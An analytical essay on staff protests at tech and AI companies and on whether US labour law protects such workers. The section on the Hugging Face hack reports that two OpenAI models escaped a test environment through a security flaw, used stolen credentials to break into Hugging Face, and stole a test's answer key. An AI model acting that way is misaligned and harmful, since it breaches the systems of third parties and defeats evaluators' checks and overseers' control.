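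The walkout brought out far more protesters than any dispute over an AI contract, but Google gave up fairly little in response. It ended forced arbitration for full-time staff, and so lost a legal advantage but no product or customer. Contractors got less, although the organisers had included them in their demands. Logic reports that more than half of Google's workforce were temporary or contract workers, who had fewer benefits and ran a greater risk of retaliation if they reported harassment. A company can often end a dispute by satisfying the workers who are hardest to replace, which leaves the rest with fewer allies.

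Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract to supply cloud computing to Israel's government. Google and Amazon say it is not for military work, but Biddle reports that it gives Israel's military and its main weapons makers access to advanced AI tools. Hundreds of workers have signed letters against the contract since 2021, and in 2024 some Google employees moved on to sit-ins at company offices. A sit-in is more disruptive than a letter, but it doesn't stop much work unless many people join. The protesters lost their jobs, and the sit-ins did Google very little harm. Google had also agreed in the contract not to halt the service in response to a boycott, so giving in would have broken its agreement with Israel's government.

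Microsoft's decision to withdraw services from one Israeli military unit is the hardest to attribute. It followed press reports about how the unit was using the services, as well as staff protests against the company's Israeli contracts more generally. Microsoft acted only on the unit in the reports, so the reports probably determined what it withdrew. Staff may have made management respond faster, but they did not get most of what they asked for.

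### Evidence from larger collections of cases

Famous campaigns are a poor guide to how often campaigns work, because people remember the dramatic ones. A few researchers have tried to collect cases more systematically.

Former tech workers, union organisers and a sociologist created the largest collection, the Collective Action in Tech archive, by searching a news database for articles in which words such as "employee" or "contract" appeared close to words such as "petition" or "strike". The archive reached 506 actions, and the Civic Tech Field Guide's *Collective Action in Tech Archive* (2022) now lists the project as "put to rest". The archive relies mostly on English-language news, so it misses unreported disputes, and it covers more office workers than warehouse or delivery workers. Nearly half of the entries about office workers concern ethics, compared with about 9% of those about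 manual workers.

Boag and colleagues split the 139 entries about ethics up to 2021 into 150 actions, of which 73 were letters or petitions and only 11 were protest strikes. The record therefore provides much evidence about what happens when tech workers state an objection, but very little about what would happen if they stopped work for weeks.

The same researchers chose three successful campaigns to study closely and did not try to estimate a success rate. Even these campaigns' success is open to doubt. In one, in December 2016, 2,843 tech workers pledged not to help build a register of Muslims in the United States. Ten companies, including Google, Microsoft and IBM, made similar commitments, and the Trump administration never pursued the register. But the companies were turning down a project that did not yet exist, and the administration may have had other reasons not to pursue it.

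Abdalla searched American newspapers up to March 2025 for actions by workers at Google and Microsoft, including actions by individuals. The search found 11,859 articles, of which 154 described a total of 153 relevant actions. About 14% of the actions concerned war or Palestine, and about twice as many concerned pay, benefits and other working conditions. Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s and then fell.

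Abdalla thinks that successes have also become rarer, partly because companies now retaliate more and write contracts that staff pressure cannot end. That may be right, and Nimbus fits it well. However, the count covers actions, not their results, so it cannot confirm that successes have become rarer. Newspapers may also have become less likely to report tech protests after 2020, which would make the fall in actions look steeper than it was.

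Pi and colleagues studied outcomes directly. They gathered 87 disputes over AI from an incident database, earlier studies and the press, and kept the 43 in which identifiable people made a specific demand of an identifiable institution. One researcher coded every case and two others checked half each. The coders disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first had missed some evidence, and resolved them together. The researchers chose cases for variety and stopped when new ones no longer added anything, so the share that succeeded can't be used to estimate the success rate of disputes in general.

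They found that institutions gave way fastest when a harm had already happened, it was clear who was responsible, and an easy alternative was available. For example, the British government took only days to drop an algorithm for grading school exams, because it could go back to teachers' assessments. Campaigns did badly when the harm was still to come and the demand threatened something central to the institution. Most staff objections to an unsafe AI decision are of this kind, since staff want to stop a release before anyone gets hurt.

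Only two of the 43 cases, Maven and Nimbus, are campaigns by staff against their own employer's AI contract. Pi and colleagues attribute the success of the Maven campaign and the failure of the Nimbus campaign to the terms of the Nimbus contract and to Google's business interests. The comparison gives this explanation some support, because staff in both campaigns were largely trying to prevent future harm, so the timing of the harm cannot explain the different results.

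Their coding also makes the Maven campaign look more successful than it does now. They record that Google abandoned the project within the year and made a lasting change to its policy, but they do not count the removal of the weapons promise in 2025. Anyone coding the campaign at the end of 2026 would have to record that Google dropped one small contract, kept its promise about weapons for under seven years and then sold the Pentagon a much more capable system.

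## What has happened when staff at leading AI labs acted together?

Staff at a leading AI lab have clearly overturned a major decision only once, in November 2023, when almost everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive it had just dismissed. Since then, staff at the leading labs have mostly signed letters. Companies have made some changes that the signers wanted, but no letter has clearly stopped a lab from training, releasing or selling a model.

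### The threat to leave OpenAI, 2023

In 2023 a non-profit's board controlled OpenAI, including the company that sold its products. The board's duty was to the non-profit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity, which it could put ahead of investors' profits. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman, the president, resigned the same day. Three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, resigned that night, according to Victor and Efrati's *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens*.

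Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced over the weekend that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and promised jobs to any colleagues who wanted to follow them. On Monday, employees published a letter telling the board that they might move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman, appointed independent successors and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to dismiss Altman. By the night of 21 November the board had agreed to take Altman back, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept his seat.

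This threat was unusually easy to believe because Microsoft had promised the employees jobs together, doing much the same work, whereas people who threaten to resign normally have to find other work. If they had left, OpenAI would have lost nearly everyone who could build or run its models. The directors could not have protected the mission by holding out, because the staff would have gone on building similar systems at Microsoft, where the board had no authority.

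Senior managers also sided with the employees. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, signed the letter. Staff who want to stop their managers from releasing a model can't expect that help, so the episode is a poor guide to how they would fare.

A more serious objection to treating it as a success is that the board was a formal check on the company, and the staff removed most of it. Many signers also stood to make large sums if Altman came back. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. The non-profit controlled the company so that somebody could overrule people with that sort of interest.

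The signers said they doubted the board's reasons, and complained in the letter that the directors had never produced written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests. Emmett Shear, who replaced Murati as interim chief executive, said that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that later reviewed the events reached a similar conclusion and blamed a breakdown in trust. If that is right, staff were not overruling a decision to hold back a dangerous system.

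That answer is only partly convincing, because a board has trouble supervising safety if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The staff hadn't heard this when they signed, and the board is partly to blame because it explained so little. But the staff also gave the directors only a few days before threatening to resign en masse.

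Nobody can tell from the signatures how many people signed for the money, how many out of loyalty to Altman, and how many because they thought the board had behaved badly. Some may have had no strong view but signed because leaving their names off would have been conspicuous once 700 of their 770 colleagues had signed.

### The right to warn, 2024

In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, which for some people were most of what they owned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused, though he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

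Altman apologised within days and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares. The company told former employees that it would not hold them to the promise. OpenAI gave up little by doing this, since it said it had never carried out the threat. Keeping the threat would have made hiring harder, because recruits had now read about it and could take jobs elsewhere.

Kokotajlo and twelve others then tried to win broader rights for staff at every AI company. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that eleven of the signers were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Their letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced AI", asked companies to tolerate open criticism, not to enforce agreements that bar criticism of risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. Their boldest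 request was that companies not punish staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers had very little leverage. The four who still worked at OpenAI could withhold their work, but they all signed anonymously. The seven former employees had no work left to withhold.

Platformer complained that the signers gave few details about the dangers they had seen. The signers wanted protection before they gave such details, but readers wanted the details to decide whether the protection was needed. A letter can do little to resolve this, because outsiders need evidence to judge a risk and confidentiality agreements forbid staff from sharing it.

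The broader demands did not change practice across the industry. The DeepMind contract that Sofia Liguori published in 2026 still barred researchers for life from disparaging the company.

### "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026

In February 2026, the Pentagon was pressing AI labs to let the military use their models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a supply chain risk. Employees at Google and OpenAI responded on 26 February with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reports that they asked the leaders of both companies to stand together and refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight.

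The signers thought the government was playing the companies off against one another. Reece (2026) quotes their reasoning: "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand." A lab that refuses alone loses the contract, and the military gets its model from a rival anyway. Refusing makes much more sense if the rivals will refuse too. Employees can't commit their companies, but they can show managers that a competitor's staff are making the same demand.

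The letter gained signers quickly. The Decoder reported an early count of nearly 50 from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget reported over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* later put the total at nearly a thousand. The Decoder also reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for the same limits on Gemini.

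The organisers worked for neither company. They checked that every signer was a current employee but let people stay anonymous, and about half did. In Granovetter's model, somebody has to go first. Outside organisers are a sensible answer to that problem, because neither company could dismiss the people who started the letter.

Altman wrote to his staff the same evening. According to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, he told them that OpenAI had long opposed using AI for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons, but that he still wanted a deal for classified work. He proposed a contract that would cover any use except those that were unlawful or unsuited to the cloud, such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. OpenAI's ideas for enforcing its limits included having researchers with security clearances track how the military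 used the models.

Anthropic's talks then collapsed, and OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI seemed to accept terms that Anthropic had rejected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the agreement. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

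Staff might have had leverage here if more of them had acted. Elon Musk's xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but Axios reports that its model was not seen as a full substitute for Anthropic's. If OpenAI and Google had both refused, the Pentagon would have had trouble replacing Anthropic. OpenAI's employees therefore had the best chance of preventing a replacement, but very few had signed before their company made its deal. The signers also hadn't said what they would do if management ignored them.

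The letter may have encouraged Altman to state his limits so quickly, but he was also responding to a public crisis at a rival, and Axios does not credit the signers. He stated the limits before the customer had rejected them, when doing so was easy.

In March, a smaller group of more than 30 OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees, including Dean, filed an amicus brief (a written argument from people who are not parties to a case) supporting Anthropic's lawsuits over the supply chain label. They signed in a personal capacity and argued that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI. The brief's influence did not depend on making any company lose money. A judge can consider the views of 30 experts as readily as those of 3,000, and Dean's name probably added more weight than another few hundred signatures would have. The brief could help Anthropic keep its limits, but it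 gave the signers no say over their own employers' contracts.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The models were the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research system. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that they found a previously unknown security flaw that let them reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems and steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI was giving them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that its tests were connected to it.

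Months before the hack, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises this account, which comes from a letter by 20 House Democrats citing *The New York Times*. In October, OpenAI ran its new monitors on a replay of the hack, and they flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The two employees thus seem to have been right about a risk that the company could have reduced, but they had no way to impose consequences for ignoring their warning.

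A week after the disclosure, staff at several companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The letter had 1,134 signers on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Deseret News (2026) put the total at 1,376 in August.

Support varied a lot between companies. The figures below come from Andrew Trask, who compared the signers on the first evening with employee counts on LinkedIn. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces them.

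| Company | Signers | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are far below the nine in ten who signed at OpenAI in 2023, but the signers were unusually senior. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had resigned over Altman's dismissal. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

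The endorsements made signing safer. Fewer than a quarter of the first-day signers of "Pacing the Frontier" were anonymous, compared with about half for "We Will Not Be Divided", which asked employers to turn down a customer. The endorsements also make "Pacing the Frontier" a weak example of staff checking a company, because employees aren't forcing anything on management when the chief executive signs too.

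The letter's demand was mild. Peter Wildeford, who runs policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause later, not a pause now. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, called the letter "softpedaling" and objected to phrases such as "may need". Thezvi agreed that it understated the danger but defended the wording, because stronger language would have lost it signatures. That is probably true, so the 1,376 signatures are not evidence that the signers would stop work, or even support a slowdown this year.

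Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, criticized the executives who signed: "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The signers had already answered this in the letter, saying that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Experts told Nolan much the same, and said labs wanted rules that would bind all of them at once. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. That concern is presumably why the signers asked for an international effort.

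The answer is more convincing for a general slowdown than for everything else a lab does. Two OpenAI employees had asked the company to monitor its own tests, which it could do without an international agreement. The signers could have demanded this of their employers as well. A specific demand that management could grant within a week would have tested their leverage better than a request to Washington.

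OpenAI's conduct that summer shows that endorsing a letter commits a company to little. On the day the letter came out, Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). But CTech, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the risks of its models, soon after disclosing the hack. Meta's chief scientist signed the letter on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs for being "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

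### What changed in September

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. One resignation seldom harms a large lab much, but colleagues who still worked there backed him, so Anthropic could not dismiss his criticism of its safety practices as one unhappy man's complaints. Lawmakers also paid attention. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face hack contributed to his resignation, even though the models involved belonged to a rival.

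OpenAI made three changes around this time that many staff wanted. On 12 September, Altman promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits of AI companies. Late in September, Brockman dropped his planned $25 million political donation.

The evidence that staff caused these changes varies in strength. NPR describes the promise about evaluators as a response to safety concerns after the hack and Coxon's resignation, and does not attribute it to pressure from employees. For the state bills, Curi relies on what researchers and employees said, and they were in a position to know but may overrate their influence. Curi also treats Brockman's cancelled donation as a sign of researchers' power, although the main evidence for that is the order of events.

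An OpenAI investor gave Curi better evidence, saying that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. The risk that researchers will leave can therefore put pressure on executives even when nobody threatens to quit. An investor also has less reason than an employee to exaggerate what staff can do.

Executives may instead have been adapting to the political backlash against AI. Curi adds that companies had come to see some regulation as inevitable, so they tried to shape it in their favour instead of resisting it. OpenAI's late support for the California bill fits this explanation well, since a company that expected a bill to pass anyway might do the same. The hack would have created pressure for outside evaluation even if every OpenAI employee had kept quiet.

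Both explanations are probably partly right. Public anger makes a disputed policy less valuable to a company, so a smaller threat from staff is enough to change it. The promise about evaluators looks least like a response to staff. The donation looks most like one, because researchers had objected to that particular group and Brockman could drop the donation overnight.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

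At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that assesses whether humans could lose control of AI systems. OpenAI had let METR examine its records. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the July letter made popular.

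OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company as saying it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its policies. OpenAI told NPR that each of them had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns. The company has not published details of the violations.

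Constantin adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research, another safety organisation that had examined OpenAI's records after the hack.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They gave their account in social media posts and in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, published on 8 October in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni). In the letter, they also deny leaking material for a September press article about whether humans could still monitor OpenAI's newest models.

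Korbak says a manager told him, without putting anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He says OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning that humans can still check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He also says that senior people knew about and supported his work, that he checked in with his managers and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He called the stated reason a pretext and invited OpenAI to put any specific concerns in writing.

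Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and she had asked its IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it. They didn't, and the executive's messages stayed mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders can't settle this from what the two sides have published. Disappearing messages would worry any company during a sensitive investigation, but they don't show that anybody shared a secret. Wang confirms that she opened the email, so the dispute there is over whether she did so by accident and whether it deserved dismissal. OpenAI may have reasons for withholding details, such as the privacy of its former employees, but without those details other staff can't tell which contacts with evaluators are safe. The researchers argue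 that this has already made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to outside auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for working with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation. The researchers did not ask for their jobs back in the letter, so OpenAI could agree to everything in it without reversing its decision.

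Wang wanted her former colleagues to take a stand, fearing that OpenAI would otherwise push out more people. The 394 OpenAI employees who had signed "Pacing the Frontier" were a group she could appeal to, but staff do not seem to have organised a response. No lawsuit, labour board complaint or settlement appears to have become public.

The clearest response came from Congress. On 29 October, the 20 House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. Constantin reports that they also wanted OpenAI to keep a pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November, and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

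The three researchers ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", which employees had posted across social media in 2023 when they wanted Altman back. Conditions were very different by 2026. In 2023 staff had known Altman as their chief executive, their own managers had supported them and Microsoft had promised them jobs. Most of the roughly 10,000 employees in 2026 had probably never worked with the three researchers, and nobody outside the company could be sure what the three had done. Anyone who organised a protest also risked losing their job, as the three had.

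### Should unelected staff have this much influence?

Some officials think that researchers now have too much say over company policy. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. Policymakers also complain that AI companies sometimes oppose regulation and sometimes support it. In the dispute with Anthropic, defence officials objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI for national security. Researchers had made it harder for Anthropic to reach a deal with the Pentagon, so officials saw a few unelected scientists as obstructing an elected government.

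A White House official disagreed, telling Curi that OpenAI was an incredible partner and pointing to a voluntary accord the company had signed with the president in September. An OpenAI spokesperson called debate inside the company a good thing but maintained that the company's technology drives its policy.

Staff can also reply that nobody elected the executives or the investors either. If researchers had kept quiet about Brockman's donation, one unelected person would have made the decision instead of several. Many of the researchers want elected governments to decide more. When Jason Wolfe of OpenAI signed "Pacing the Frontier", he wrote that democratic processes, not individual labs, should settle the pace of AI progress.

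This reply is strong when staff ask for laws, but weaker when the government is the customer. "We Will Not Be Divided" asked the signers' companies to refuse something that an elected government wanted and said was lawful. But refusing to supply a service is different from deciding policy. The government could buy from another company, as it did when OpenAI signed an agreement, or ask Congress for new powers. The officials' complaint would be stronger if no other company could supply what they needed.

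A separate problem is that employees who own shares have a financial interest in what their lab does. In 2023 staff had a clear financial reason to want Altman back. In 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at a possible value of $1 trillion, according to CTech, and a delayed or cancelled release could reduce the value of employees' shares. Most of the time, this gives staff a reason to stay quiet about danger. Researchers who call for a slowdown are usually arguing against their own financial interest, which makes their warnings more believable. Critics answer that regulation can protect established labs from new competitors, so even a safety letter could make its signers richer. The Next Web notes that this motive is alleged, not proven, and it is hard to reconcile with Kokotajlo's readiness to lose most of his family's wealth.

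Most employees also have far less leverage than elite researchers. Only about 4% of the employees in Trask's count had signed "Pacing the Frontier" by the first evening. Union members can at least vote on their demands and replace their representatives. A researcher who persuades an executive in private represents nobody else, and colleagues who disagree may never hear about the conversation.

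## Does US law protect staff who protest an unsafe AI decision?

American labour law protects employees who act together over their own pay, safety and working conditions. It does much less for those who act together to protect the public, as most staff who object to an unsafe AI decision are trying to do. Whether they have any legal protection against dismissal can therefore depend on how they word their demands.

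Most Americans without a union work "at will", so their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason. The main protection for group protest is Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which gives employees, whether or not they belong to a union, a right to act together ("concerted activities") for collective bargaining or "mutual aid or protection". An employer that punishes them for this commits an unfair labour practice, and the National Labor Relations Board can order it to reinstate anyone it dismissed.

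In *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the board's order to reinstate, with back pay, seven non-union machinists whom a Baltimore company had fired for walking out. They had gone home on a bitterly cold morning in January 1959 because the factory's furnace had broken down. The Court ruled in their favor even though they had broken a rule against leaving without permission and had made no specific demand. The company was already repairing the furnace, so the walkout may have been unnecessary, but the Court held that this made no difference.

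AI staff would have to pass the same tests as the machinists. They must be employees covered by the Act, act together, act in their own interests as employees, and avoid methods that would forfeit their protection.

### Who the Act covers

The Act excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement to hire, dismiss, promote, discipline or direct others, or whose recommendations strongly influence those decisions. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers who make company policy. Coverage depends on duties rather than job title, so a "marketing manager" with no staff may be covered, while a "research scientist" who leads six people and recommends their promotions may not be.

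This is a problem for campaigns at AI labs, because the researchers who are hardest to replace often lead teams. Some signers of the April 2026 letter against Google's classified Pentagon deal were directors or vice presidents. Google could probably have dismissed most of these senior signers for signing without breaching Section 7, whatever the letter was about, so their protection came from how much Google wanted to keep them.

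Some employers fall outside the Act. SpaceX dismissed eight engineers over an open letter criticising Elon Musk, and in 2024 the labour board issued a complaint on their behalf. In January 2026 a separate agency, the National Mediation Board, gave its opinion in *53 NMB No. 8* (2026). It agreed with SpaceX that the company belongs under the Railway Labor Act, which governs railways and airlines, partly because rockets travel through the air on their way to space. The labour board then dropped the engineers' case. According to Bloomberg's *US Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026), the railway law has no equivalent protection for collective action.

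That decision could matter for AI because SpaceX merged with Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports. An xAI engineer thinking of signing a letter can't be confident that Section 7 applies, though a court might well treat people who train chatbots separately, since they have little in common with airline crews.

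### Acting together

Action is "concerted" if employees take it together, or if one employee acts with the authority of others, tries to start group action, or brings a group's complaint to management. An open letter or a walkout easily meets this definition.

A remark by one person is harder to classify. In a 2019 case called *Alstate Maintenance*, a supervisor asked four airport baggage handlers to help with a soccer team's equipment, and one replied that they had done a similar job the year before without getting a tip. All four then walked away. The board ruled that the remark was not concerted, in part because the man later testified that it was "just a comment". Shahriari-Parsa, a labour lawyer, objected in 2021 that efforts to organise usually begin with a complaint, not a proposal to strike. The board overruled the decision in 2023, but a later board could bring it back.

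An engineer who writes "this release is reckless" in a company chat may have less protection than one who also asks "who wants to raise it with management?". Someone who goes alone to the chief executive with an objection, and speaks only for themselves, probably has no protection under Section 7.

### Whose interests the action serves

Most protests over AI would have difficulty meeting the "mutual aid or protection" requirement. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), in which a Texas paper company stopped employees from handing out a union newsletter on its property. Two parts of the newsletter were political. One urged readers to oppose adding the state's "right-to-work" law, which banned compulsory union membership, to the state constitution. The other criticised the president for vetoing a minimum wage increase, although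 the company's employees already earned more than the minimum.

The Court rejected the company's argument that Section 7 covers only disputes that an employer has the power to settle. Employees can seek better conditions through legislators, courts and government agencies, and they can support people who work for other employers. But their action must relate to "employees' interests as employees", and the Court left the board to decide case by case when that connection is too weak.

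Gaskins collects many of the results in *Sustainability Meets Solidarity*, a 2026 article about climate protests at work. In one case, a GHR Energy employee told a state agency and the US Senate that the company was discharging hazardous waste into a waterway. The board ruled that the Act protected this testimony because the waste also endangered the workers who handled it. In another case, ship workers asked the Coast Guard for stricter licensing of ships' engineers. The Act protected them too, partly because their own safety on board was at stake.

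Employees who spoke only about other people's safety received less protection. In *Five Star Transportation* (2007), school bus drivers in Belchertown, Massachusetts, wrote to the school district to oppose a contract with a new bus company, Five Star. Some feared worse pay and conditions. Others wrote only about the children's safety, complaining that Five Star maintained its buses badly and employed drivers with criminal records. Five Star won the contract and refused to hire drivers who had written letters. The board ruled that the Act protected the drivers who had written about their own jobs, but not those who had written only about general safety.

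The board has repeatedly treated complaints about patient care the same way. In a 2004 case, *Orchard Park*, nursing home staff called a state hotline about excessive heat in the building. The board found that the law did not protect them because they were worried about the residents. A federal appeals court had protected factory workers who petitioned over excessive heat, but those workers had complained about its effect on themselves.

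Staff who protest a danger to the public therefore have much weaker legal protection than staff who protest a danger to themselves. Oddly, a nurse who complains that short staffing exhausts her is better protected than one who complains that it is killing patients. The usual defence of this rule is that Congress passed the Act to deal with conflict between employers and workers, and that other laws and agencies protect patients and passengers. This defence is weaker for AI, because fewer such laws exist and regulators know less than staff about what a new model can do.

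Staff would probably fail if they replied that a model dangerous enough to harm everyone could harm them too. The GHR workers handled the waste and the ship workers lived with the engineers' mistakes, but an AI researcher faces a catastrophe as a member of the public, with no extra exposure from the job.

AI staff have a stronger claim to protection when they act out of concern for their own jobs. When engineers at a firm called Kaiser wrote to Congress in the 1970s to oppose looser immigration rules for foreign engineers, the board ruled that the Act protected them because they feared for their jobs. Researchers who ask Congress to slow automated AI development could make a similar argument, because those systems may replace them. "Pacing the Frontier" would probably have had firmer protection if it had been partly about AI staff's own jobs, though it might have persuaded fewer people outside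 the industry.

The law can also protect employees who act on behalf of a colleague. In *American Federation for Children* (2023), the board protected workers who campaigned for an employer to rehire a former colleague, partly because that person might support them in a later dispute. OpenAI staff who campaigned to bring back the three safety researchers dismissed in 2026 would have had a good claim to the same protection. Their legal position would have been weaker if they had instead demanded the safety measures those researchers wanted.

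When a group has several purposes, the board looks for the main one. In *Samsonite* (1973), it protected newsletters about wages and plant safety that also criticised capitalism and recommended a history of Native Americans, treating these additions as "gratuitous remarks". Gaskins suggests that climate campaigners could use this rule to mention wider harms in a letter that is mostly about work. However, there is no formula for how much other material is too much. In *Eastex*, the appeals court had said that including some protected material could not extend protection to material that was "significantly not protected", and the Supreme Court declined to decide the point.

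### How staff can lose protection

Staff with a proper purpose can still lose protection because of how they act. In *Washington Aluminum*, the Supreme Court said that protection does not cover action that is unlawful, violent or in breach of contract, or action so disloyal that it is "indefensible".

The rule on disloyalty comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Labor Board v. Electrical Workers* (1953), usually called *Jefferson Standard* after the employer, a broadcaster in Charlotte, North Carolina. During a contract dispute, technicians distributed 5,000 handbills that asked whether Charlotte was a "second-class city" and complained that the new television station showed only filmed programmes. The handbills mentioned neither the union nor the dispute. The company fired the technicians, and the Court held that the firings were lawful because the technicians had attacked the company's product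 without connecting the attack to their own grievances.

The NLRB's *Concerted Activity*, a short guide for employees, says they can still lose protection by publicly disparaging their employer's product without connecting the complaint to a labor dispute. They can also lose it by making statements that are egregiously offensive or that they know to be false. The rule on disparagement is a serious obstacle for AI staff, because an open letter that calls a model dangerous disparages the company's product almost by definition. Signers are safer if they keep the letter inside the company or explain in it how the release affects their work. Staff who publish a confidential test result give the company a separate reason to dismiss them.

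The Act protects a single walkout over working conditions, such as Google's in 2018, but generally not a planned series of short ones. In 2019 the board ruled that Walmart had lawfully disciplined employees who took part in a run of brief strikes. The objection to such intermittent strikes is that employees can keep disrupting the business while drawing most of their wages. A lab could probably discipline engineers who walked out for an hour every Friday.

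In a partial strike, staff stay at work and accept their pay but refuse some of their tasks. The board and the courts usually don't protect them. In a well-known 1946 case, employees of the mail-order company Montgomery Ward processed most orders but refused those from another of its plants, where workers were on strike. An appeals court held that they could not choose which parts of the job to do. Staff who refuse work on only one unsafe project would therefore usually be unprotected too. The nine Google engineers who declined to build the "air gap" in 2018 used perhaps the most effective tactic in that campaign, but the law would probably not have protected them. They would have had a better claim if they had stopped all their work over a grievance of their own, though that would have been a much greater sacrifice.

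Even strikers whom the Act protects can lose their jobs to replacements. In *Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court wrote that an employer doesn't have to dismiss replacements when the strikers want to return. An employer can't dismiss people for an economic strike, meaning one over pay or conditions, but it can fill their jobs permanently. Strikers who offer to return get priority for suitable vacancies. An employer may not permanently replace people who strike against its unfair labour practices, such as the dismissal of an organiser.

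The threat of permanent replacement under *Mackay* may be fairly small for a researcher who would take a lab months to replace. It is larger for support staff and for engineers doing routine work, and it gives them a reason to return to work early.

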